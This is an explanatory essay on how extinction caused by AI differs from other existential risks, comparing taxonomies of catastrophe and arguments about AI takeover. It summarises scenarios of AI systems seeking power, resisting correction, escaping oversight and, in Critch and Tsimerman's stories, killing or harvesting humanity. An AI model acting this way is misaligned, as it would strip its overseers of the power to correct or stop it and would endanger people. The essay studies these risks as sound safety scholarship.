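# How extinction by AI is distinguished from other existential risks

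## What an existential risk is, and where extinction by AI falls

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual candidates include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered germs and artificial intelligence (AI). One of the best-known warnings about AI is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

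This list mixes different kinds of items. "Extinction from AI" names both a cause and a result, while pandemics and nuclear war are only causes, and either could happen and leave most people alive. The signatories agreed that the danger deserves priority, but they did not have to agree on how AI would kill everyone or how likely that was. Their claim is much weaker than the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which includes the words "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The Center deliberately kept the statement short. It explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion".

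*Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) quotes an email in which the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including the making of bioweapons. In the press release, he listed "disempowerment" alongside misinformation as an immediate risk, separate from the threat that future AI systems could pose to human existence. Other researchers use the term "permanent disempowerment" for one of the ways humanity could lose its future altogether.

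### Extinction and the other endpoints

Most definitions go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom argued that even a Nazi-style regime would not qualify if it lasted only a decade, because humanity could eventually recover.

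Whether something counts as a "risk" here depends on what people can know at the time. Bostrom includes the first atomic test among existential risks because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. Likewise, an AI system that turned out to be harmless could still have been a risk when its makers switched it on.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, tightened the wording by requiring that extinction be "premature" and that the potential at stake be for "desirable" development. Humanity would therefore suffer no existential catastrophe if it flourished for a long time and died out in the heat death of the universe. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines existential catastrophe more simply as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential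 catastrophe*, discusses whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value. The choice matters because an event that made every good future very unlikely, without ruling any of them out, would wipe out most of the expected value but, strictly speaking, leave the potential untouched.

In *The Precipice*, Ord names three endpoints in which humanity could get stuck: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is "locked into a terrible form". The version of the third that comes up most often with AI is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real say over the future.

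Bostrom puts some futures in which people survive in the same category as extinction. His reason draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger gap between peace and the 99% war. He thought the gap between 99% and 100% was very much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion. If losing that future is what makes extinction so bad, then any event that destroys the same future is comparably serious, whether or not anyone survives. In his main argument Bostrom assumes that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists, which not everyone will accept. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will think the 99% war already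 involves nearly all of the loss, and will have little reason to rank a stagnant but comfortable future with extinction.

The 99% war also shows how a global catastrophe differs from an existential one. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may still recover, and researchers have no agreed threshold for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), mentions one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza, which killed 1 to 5% of humanity, meets the first threshold but not the second. Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether it is permanent, and the death toll matters only as far as it affects that. Bostrom expected in 2013 that survivors would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs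 to explain why survivors would fail to rebuild. He had suggested in 2002 that they might fail because the easily reached coal and oil might be gone.

Extinction is by far the easiest existential catastrophe to discuss because it is clearly permanent, whereas calling a surviving civilisation hopelessly flawed requires a value judgement, as Bostrom concedes. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction remains the "most striking and most graspable" form, and Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone. ÓhÉigeartaigh, whose review asks what could kill everyone, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for that purpose. Equating the two does no harm in that review, but it does more harm in discussions of AI, because many AI scenarios leave people alive.

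### Source, pathway and endpoint

The source of a catastrophe is what starts it, such as an asteroid, a war, a germ, or an AI system. The pathway is the chain of causes that follows, and the endpoint is the state in which the chain stops. In the nuclear scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh considers most credible, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sun for years, harvests fail, and people starve. That pathway could end in humanity's recovery, its permanent collapse, or, conceivably, its extinction.

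AI scenarios have the same structure. Bostrom's 2002 list includes superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect, twice. In one scenario, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system, including people, into a giant calculating device. In the other, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the mistaken goals its makers gave it, but the world continues. The table sorts risks by source and endpoint, using examples adapted from the same paper.

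| | Extinction | Another permanent endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is the source** | A superintelligence turns the planet into computing hardware, and nobody survives | An AI system with mistaken goals takes over, and people live on without ever regaining a say |
| **Something else is the source** | A large asteroid hits the Earth and kills everyone | A nuclear war destroys civilisation, and the survivors never rebuild it |

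Existential risks can be divided into four categories by whether AI is the cause and whether the outcome is human extinction. Extinction by AI is one of these categories. The claim that AI is an existential risk covers both extinction and other existential catastrophes caused by AI, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other. For example, showing that an AI system could take over does not show that it would kill everyone, which requires a further argument.

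Some cases fit the table badly. If a terrorist designs a virus with an AI system's help, the choice of row depends on how far back one traces the cause, and counting the case in both rows overstates the total. Machine successors are even harder to classify. Bostrom's definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", and in 2013 he said explicitly that he did not mean the species *Homo sapiens*, so an AI built on Earth might qualify. If machines killed every human and built their own civilisation, whether the future had been lost would depend on that civilisation's value. Bostrom imagines a wealthy civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so the world is uninhabited in the sense that matters, and he classes it as a flawed future. In plain usage, it would still be human extinction, because no humans would be left.

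### What the AI terms mean

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. It can be harmless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. According to the report, misalignment can lead to a loss of control only if the system is also capable enough to undermine oversight and people have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm.

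Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop important AI systems. Definitions differ over how lasting it has to be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and sets no condition about regaining that ability. A company that could not shut down a model for one afternoon might therefore meet the European definition but fall far short of the one Bengio and colleagues use.

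Even a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that much of the writing on the subject moves from losing control of AI systems to losing the ability to influence the world, without always making clear how the first would cause the second.

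An AI takeover is a narrower category, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, whether or not people survive. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, this is what most people mean by loss of control. But people can also lose control gradually, without any seizure of power, as they come to rely on AI for important decisions. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control.

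In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do great harm, and the system may work exactly as they intend. Misuse can overlap with loss of control, since a person could instruct an AI system to escape human oversight.

A risk factor makes other catastrophes more likely without being the catastrophe itself. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, which takes the idea from Ord, pairs it with a "security factor" that makes catastrophes less likely. AI can be a risk factor too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces causal routes from AI to existential risks through AI's effects on power and on the security of information. These routes require only capabilities that AI already had. If AI helped cause a nuclear war in this way, the war would still belong in the lower row of the table.

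### Why researchers keep the pathways apart

Different existential risks need different remedies. Preventing an asteroid impact requires detecting the asteroid early and diverting it with a rocket. Developers can reduce the risk of AI misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from dangerous people, while misalignment requires better training methods and limits on what an AI system is allowed to access. Progress on one risk can also make another worse. An AI system that obeyed its owners perfectly would remove much of the worry about misalignment, but it would also be well suited to a small group that wanted to impose its own values on the world permanently, a scenario that Bostrom described in 2002.

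The evidence about extinction by AI also differs from the evidence about natural risks. Astronomers can catalogue asteroids, and the human species has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that such dangers rarely kill everyone. Bostrom stressed in 2013 that we can't draw the same reassurance about new technologies, because humanity has no history of surviving them. Researchers studying AI rely much more on argument, laboratory experiments and expert opinion, and the experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible. A one-in-a-thousand estimate based on a researcher's hunch is therefore not comparable to one calculated from impact craters.

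Existential risks also differ in the chance of recovery. Extinction leaves none. After a collapse, survivors can keep trying to recover, for centuries if they have to. An AI system that had taken over might work against them, whereas an asteroid would not. Responders can still do something while recovery is possible, so *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its scheme of responses on the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible".

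Classifying existential risks by source makes it easy to overlook how they can act together. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats, and that the most plausible extinction scenarios involving germs may combine them with other causes.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to compare the pathways. Classification schemes set out which outcomes are possible and where they overlap, but they don't show how likely any outcome is. Theoretical arguments give reasons why AI systems might seize power, or might ruin the future without seizing it, but their conclusions depend on their premises. The historical and physical record, together with models and scenario studies, helps show what it would take to kill everyone, and it is most informative about dangers that have occurred before.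 Surveys and forecasts show what people believe, but some of those people have no more data than anyone else. Tests and incidents show how existing AI systems behave, so any conclusion they support about much stronger systems is an extrapolation. Psychologists and other social scientists study how people judge these risks and divide their attention among them, which can explain why one account of how humanity might end gets more attention than the others, but not whether that account is true.

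## How researchers classify the ways humanity could end

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to classify the disasters that could end humanity or cripple its future. The schemes differ mainly because researchers designed them to answer different questions. Some sort disasters by the state the world ends up in, and others by the stage at which people could have stopped them, by who intended them, or by what went wrong in building and using AI. The easiest way to compare the schemes is to classify the same event under each. Suppose a few people design a virus with the help of an AI system and release it, and the pandemic kills everyone. Some schemes count this as an AI catastrophe and others as a biological one.

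### By endpoint

Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and divided it into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", roughly a civilisation with powers far beyond today's. In a shriek, someone reaches posthumanity, but the result is a very narrow slice of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things that made it worth having.

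In Bostrom's classification, a nuclear war that killed everyone would be a bang, and one whose survivors never rebuilt would be a crunch. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs. If a small group used the first superintelligence to permanently impose its own values on the world, that would be a shriek. The whimper that worried him most was a long evolutionary process that would erode humanity's core values.

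Bostrom's list of "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that cause extinction, includes a virus made by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". Badly programmed superintelligence is a separate entry, one place higher. He wrote the list two decades before people could ask a chatbot about virology, and it has no place for a disaster that belongs under both entries, such as a virus made with an AI's help.

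His definition of a bang is also hard to apply to some cases. He counts the superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator as a bang, although the machine, arguably a form of intelligent life from Earth, would survive. If humanity dwindled away over three centuries, the end would be too gradual for a bang, but it would not be a crunch either, because a crunch requires human life to continue.

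In 2013 he redefined his classes in relation to technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. Human extinction now means dying out before that point, whether quickly or slowly, and permanent stagnation means surviving without ever reaching it. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. The AI-assisted virus counts as human extinction, a class that does not distinguish between causes.

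In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply three endpoints much like Ord's to AI alone: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They call a collapse or a loss of influence permanent only if people have no realistic way left to reverse it. A society's failure to recover for a century, for example, does not show that it never will. They include harmful human use among the ways AI could lead to these endpoints, so they would classify the virus as an AI route to extinction.

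They also point out that the endpoints can overlap. Extinction would also end civilisation and humanity's control over its future, and a society that had collapsed permanently might also be powerless. This makes the probabilities hard to combine. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints. If the endpoints are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% risk of at least one. The total risk would be 10% if the endpoints always occurred together, and 30% if no two ever did.

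### By the stage at which people could stop it

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg took a more practical approach in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, looking for the points at which people could intervene. They considered only extinction, not other existential catastrophes. A disaster has to get past three layers of defence before it kills everyone. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive even after a global catastrophe. Each risk therefore gets three labels, for its origin, scaling and endgame.

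| Stage | Class | How the risk gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | Nobody causes it | A large asteroid approaches the Earth |
| Origin | Unseen | A few people cause it without knowing the danger | A new technology has effects its makers did not foresee |
| Origin | Accident | A few people cause it, knowing that it could happen but not wanting it | A faulty warning system starts a nuclear war |
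| Origin | Malicious | A few people want the harm | Terrorists release a virus |
| Origin | Latent | Many people cause it without knowing the danger | The climate turns out to be far more sensitive to fossil fuels than expected |
| Origin | Commons | Many people know about the damage and carry on | Countries fail to act together on global warming |
| Origin | Conflict | Many people harm each other deliberately | A conventional war escalates |
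| Scaling | Large | The damage is global before anyone can respond | An asteroid hits |
| Scaling | Leverage | A few steps multiply the damage enormously | A handful of people set off a nuclear chain of command |
| Scaling | Cascading | The damage grows through many smaller steps | An epidemic spreads from person to person |
| Endgame | Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere people could be | A burst of gamma rays strikes the whole planet |
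| Endgame | Vector | People carry it wherever they go | A deadly virus has a long incubation period |
| Endgame | Agency | Someone or something tries to reach everybody | A hostile machine intelligence looks for survivors |
| Endgame | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Dust blocks the sun and crops fail for years |
| Endgame | Capability | Society loses an ability it needs in the long run | Civilisation collapses, and a later disaster kills the survivors |

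Two disasters with the same source can get different labels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm and ends in a nuclear winter, which they class as accident, leverage and habitat. In another example, a conventional war turns nuclear, civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. They class this as conflict, leverage and capability. Better warning systems would help in the first case, while the second calls for diplomacy and ways to preserve knowledge.

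Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a pandemic engineered by terrorists as malicious (origin), cascading (scaling) and vector (endgame). These labels would stay the same if an AI system helped the terrorists. Their AI example is an agent that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They class it as unseen, leverage and agency, so it shares no label with the pandemic. The difference in endgame is probably the most important. A virus does not search for submarine crews or people in shelters, but an agent might, and it could also anticipate their plans for survival.

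The label "unseen" no longer fits this case well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose it because nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave in this way. Since then, the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned of extinction from AI. If one of their systems now killed everyone, "accident" would be the better label, because its makers would have foreseen the possibility and not wanted it. A risk can therefore change class as people learn more about it, even if the danger stays the same.

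The three layers also give a formula for the probability that a risk causes extinction, *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is 0.1. Then *p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the danger is an agent that hunts for survivors, *e* might rise to 0.5 while the other factors stay the same, which gives *p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Extinction is then five times as likely, although a catastrophe is no more likely to start or spread. Much of the disagreement about extinction by AI is about *e*. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined it for several methods that an AI system might use.

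Halving any factor halves the total. For the agent that hunts survivors, reducing *c* from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers *p* to 0.25%. Reducing *e* from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same effect, although it is a larger cut in percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times each factor can be halved with the money available. A factor close to 1 may be very hard to halve. For instance, once a large asteroid has hit, hardly anything can stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. With a large enough budget, they would usually strengthen every layer that has a decent chance of working, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out.

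The formula is easy to misuse because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. A virus that has already spread despite every quarantine is probably unusually dangerous, so its chance of killing everyone is higher than a typical virus's. Using the figure for a typical virus as *e* therefore gives an answer that is too low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also acknowledge that they ignore interactions between the layers. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research into a treatment.

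### By who intended it

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They use "omnicide" to mean an event that kills all or almost all humans. Their decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from intentional ones, then sorts the intentional ones into four branches according to whether states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI itself intended the killing. When an event fits more than one branch, they put it in the earliest one, so that no event appears twice.

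They write a story for each branch. In the story about institutions, robotics companies automate their mines and factories until they no longer need the outside economy, and their staff become more loyal to the companies than to their countries. Spy drones from an authoritarian state approach one company's site. The company destroys the drones and then, without permission, attacks the drone bases abroad. When its own government tries to bring it under control, the company responds with a secret cyberattack, and armed conflicts break out between robotics companies and governments around the world. Another company has secretly developed a germ weapon, together with a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the germ and tries to use the vaccine as a bargaining chip. This fails, and most humans die in the following months.

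In the unintentional story, most people starve without any such attack. Robots gain legal rights, outcompete people at nearly everything, and cover the farmland with solar panels because growing food for humans is no longer profitable. In the story about states, military drones respond automatically whenever a rival crosses a line, and each response sets off a larger one. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse killing humanity in simulated worlds until their plan works. The AI story ends with two AI systems in charge of the world. They keep the surviving humans entertained until the machine economy can run without people, then harvest the survivors as raw material.

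The AI-assisted virus belongs in the branch for individuals, or for institutions if a company is behind it. AI comes last in the tree, so its branch contains only cases in which no state, institution or individual intended to kill. If a terrorist released an AI system with orders to kill everyone, the event would count under individuals, however independently the system acted. The AI branch could therefore have a low total even if AI systems did much of the killing.

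Critch and Tsimerman also count an omnicide as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and the killing got out of hand. They compare this to the way courts treat bystanders' deaths in a planned murder. Because they include the death of *almost* all humans, an omnicide need not be an extinction. In the germ weapon story, most people die, but enough might survive to rebuild. The tree therefore does not distinguish between the deaths of 99% and 100% of people, the difference that mattered most to Parfit.

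### By what goes wrong with AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the risks by cause. Malicious use, which includes AI-assisted bioterrorism, is the intentional cause. An AI race is the structural cause, because competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks, such as leaks and poor safety practices, are the accidental cause. Rogue AIs are the internal cause, because the danger comes from systems that their makers can't control.

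One disaster can have several of these causes. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a race that leads a company to spend less on information security, so that one of its AI systems leaks to someone with bad intentions. If that person then used it to make a virus, the race, the company's carelessness and the malice would all have contributed. Because causes overlap in this way, the shares of total risk involving each one would add up to more than 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues also say AI could greatly increase "existing risks of bioterrorism", so they treat the same pandemic both as an AI risk and as a worse version of an old biological one.

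Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates each risk on seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether anyone meant the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI does damage by succeeding at something or by failing.
- **Entity:** whether the risk comes from humans, from AI, or from both.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent causes the harm or many agents do so by interacting.
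- **Linearity:** whether the causes follow one another in a straight line or feed back on each other.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over onto others.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Chin applies these dimensions to six risks, including attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which covers the AI-assisted virus. Chin rates such attacks as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. Sudden loss of control, which Chin equates with an AI takeover, gets the same rating on five of the seven dimensions, but the entity is AI instead of humans and the intent can vary. The two risks can also involve the same kind of weapon. In Chin's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity.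 Studying the virus might therefore not reveal which of the two risks had occurred.

Some of the ratings are hard to accept. "Internalised" means the harm stays mostly with those directly involved in the activity, which is a strange description of a pandemic, let alone human extinction. Chin also rates the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and these examples suggest that the ratings are too.

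*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies them in two ways. The first is by the entity that causes the risk, its intent, and whether the risk occurs before or after the system's release. The second is by area of harm, and it places weapons development under misuse. In about a fifth of the risks they coded, the source was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. The virus could arguably be one of these, since the terrorists and the AI system might each have failed alone. Slattery and colleagues also found a common trade-off among the earlier frameworks. Many cover a wide range of risks but have overlapping categories, while others have more distinct categories but leave risks out.

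### Which schemes count the pandemic as an AI risk

| Scheme | Where the AI-assisted pandemic goes | Labelled as an AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Bang, through an engineered germ | No |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Human extinction | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Malicious, cascading, vector | No |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, through harmful human use of AI | Yes |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intentional, by individuals | Yes |
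| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Yes |
| Chin | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | Yes |
| Slattery and colleagues | Misuse, through weapons and mass harm | Yes |

The schemes made for AI all label the pandemic as an AI risk, while the general schemes do not. Neither group is mistaken, since people who study AI collect every disaster to which AI contributes, and people who study existential risk as a whole have long had a separate heading for pandemics. Problems arise when someone adds or compares one group's figure for AI and the other's figure for pandemics.

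Bostrom describes estimating humanity's prospects directly, by assigning a probability to each way of failing and subtracting the sum from one. This works only if no disaster is counted twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 1% from an AI takeover, 1% from a pandemic people engineer without AI, and 2% from a pandemic they engineer with AI's help. If these are separate events, the total is 4%. An AI researcher who counts every disaster involving AI would report a risk of 3%. A biologist who counts every engineered pandemic would also report 3%. Adding the two reports gives 6% instead of 4%, because both include the 2% for AI-assisted pandemics.

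Counting the overlap only once corrects the total, but the ranking still depends on which category the overlap is assigned to. If all the AI-assisted pandemics are counted under AI, then AI is three times as dangerous as engineered germs, at 3% against 1%. If they are counted under germs, the ranking is reversed. A headline about the greatest threat to humanity could therefore change even though nobody's estimate of what is likely to happen has changed.

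Published forecasts can run into this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast existential and catastrophic risks. The institute left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because it was concerned about spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in a separate survey. Anyone adding the survey's answers to the tournament's AI forecasts would need to know whether each forecaster had counted AI-assisted pandemics as an AI risk, a pathogen risk, or both.

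It also matters whether a pandemic that involved AI would have happened without it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens, and they assume that the risk is proportional to this number. If AI raised the number to 300,000, and all of them used AI, then every engineered pandemic would involve AI. But the original 30,000 could have created pathogens without it, so AI would account for nine-tenths of the risk. If AI only doubled the number, it would account for half. Once AI is a routine tool in biology, its use will be very weak evidence that a pandemic would not have happened without it.

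I think the best practice depends on the purpose.

Each disaster should be counted only once when adding up the total risk, but it makes sense to list an AI-assisted pandemic under both AI and pandemics when choosing remedies, because both kinds of remedy work on it. Restricting access to the most dangerous AI models would make the virus harder to design, and better biosecurity would help whether or not its makers had used AI. Biosecurity might even help against an AI system that tried to use a germ to take over.

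### What the schemes leave out

Some classifications leave out extinction through falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman exclude it, along with extinction through infertility, because they are concerned with killing. Bostrom left a gradual loss of fertility off his 2002 list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, however, count an environmental change that pushed births below replacement as a habitat risk. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that technology might still save it.

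Some researchers divide AI risks into decisive ones, which come from a single event, and accumulative ones, which build up from smaller harms. For AI, the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues has a more serious gap. It has no term for slow disempowerment, in which people gradually hand over their decisions and never get them back, because this process may never look like a catastrophe or kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki address this by splitting the total risk into two parts. The first is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to a permanent endpoint. The second is the chance of reaching such an endpoint without a catastrophe. They insist that anyone who leaves out the second part must openly assume it is zero.

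Bostrom dealt with unknown dangers by adding "something unforeseen" to each of his four classes. Critch and Tsimerman can claim to cover every omnicide because an intent to kill either exists or does not, but their "unintentional" category includes disasters with little else in common. The schemes made for AI leave out asteroids and volcanoes, so researchers can't use them to compare extinction by AI with extinction from natural causes.

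None of these schemes shows how likely its classes are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have seven origins, three kinds of scaling and five endgames, which makes 105 combinations, some of them very far-fetched. A natural risk with an agency endgame, for example, would presumably require hostile aliens. How often a risk appears in the literature doesn't show how likely it is either. Slattery and colleagues found risks from interacting AI agents in only 7% of the frameworks, but that figure measures how many authors wrote about them. In 2002 Bostrom did rank his bangs, roughly and by his own judgement, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top, above both nuclear war and superintelligence, but his definitions don't depend on that order.

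## Arguments for treating AI takeover as a risk of its own

An AI system that helps a terrorist design a virus contributes to an existing danger, but in a takeover the AI system is itself the source of the danger. The argument for classifying takeover separately is that such a system could plan, adapt to people's defences, switch from one means of harm to another, and stop survivors from recovering. An asteroid can't do any of this. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, but only through chance mutations, and it can't respond to a successful quarantine by attacking the power grid.

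An AI system's ability to plan affects how researchers should estimate the risk of extinction. They can estimate the chances of a germ or a nuclear war killing everyone roughly separately. A hostile AI system would link these risks, because it could choose whichever method people had defended against least, or use several at once. Tighter control over the sale of synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist who had no other plan, but it would do less to stop an AI system that had several others.

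Human enemies can plan too, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* became public in 2021, lists some ways in which AI systems would differ from them in a war. Germs would not infect AI systems, and they could keep backup copies of themselves. They might also lack a "return address", the known location a state needs to deter an attacker by threatening to strike back. Carlsmith adds that people would have advantages too, since most of the world's infrastructure suits human users.

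The usual explanation of why an AI system would seek power is instrumental convergence, an idea that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power and with nobody able to switch the system off, so systems with very different goals might all pursue these things. They would not need to hate people or value power for its own sake. Carlsmith considers power-seeking the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to become an existential catastrophe. A faulty system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to correct it.

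But a system can seek power and fail to get it. An AI system might outperform every individual scientist and still lose to a government with thousands of staff and AI systems of its own. Carlsmith notes that it might need more computing power, which comes from chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and that new weapons could require laboratories, workers and slow experiments. These are hard to hide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more confident that an AI system would win. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls this thesis unproven and says that questions remain open,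 including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

A takeover doesn't require one system to defeat all the others. As Carlsmith points out, no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it. The comparison shows what disempowerment might look like, but it is weak evidence that disempowerment will happen, because chimpanzees never had the chance to design humans, test them and decide whether to release them.

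### Two premises and four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) reduces the case for AI as an existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two main ways for each to fail.

In a **technical plateau**, nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI system because the science is too hard. One argument for a plateau is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, since millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. The plateau would also have to rule out systems that terrorists could use to destroy humanity, and last for the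 few thousand years that the paper considers.

In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to cover the whole world, and every country and company would be tempted to break it, because the winner of the race would enjoy the benefits while everyone shared the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban. Small accidents are likely but persuade few people, and an accident big enough to persuade everyone is much less likely. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and governments still allow them. None of the precedents in the paper has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

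In the **alignment** story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. They need not be benevolent. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics would qualify if it left people alone. But it would still need electricity and chips, and it might resist people's attempts to control it. Indifferent systems would also be bad products. Cappelen and colleagues expect that if one flew off into space, its makers would build another that they could use.

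**Oversight** means that people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them. Every method relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over thousands of years. If the risk of a fatal failure is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

That calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If it were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after, the total would never exceed 2%, however long humanity lasted. Cappelen and colleagues anticipate the reply that the risk might fall because AI systems could help make AI safer. They expect safety to be sometimes ahead of the dangers and sometimes behind them as new capabilities appear, so that dangerous periods keep coming back. The case against oversight depends heavily on this prediction, which they support with reasoning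 about how technology develops rather than with measurements.

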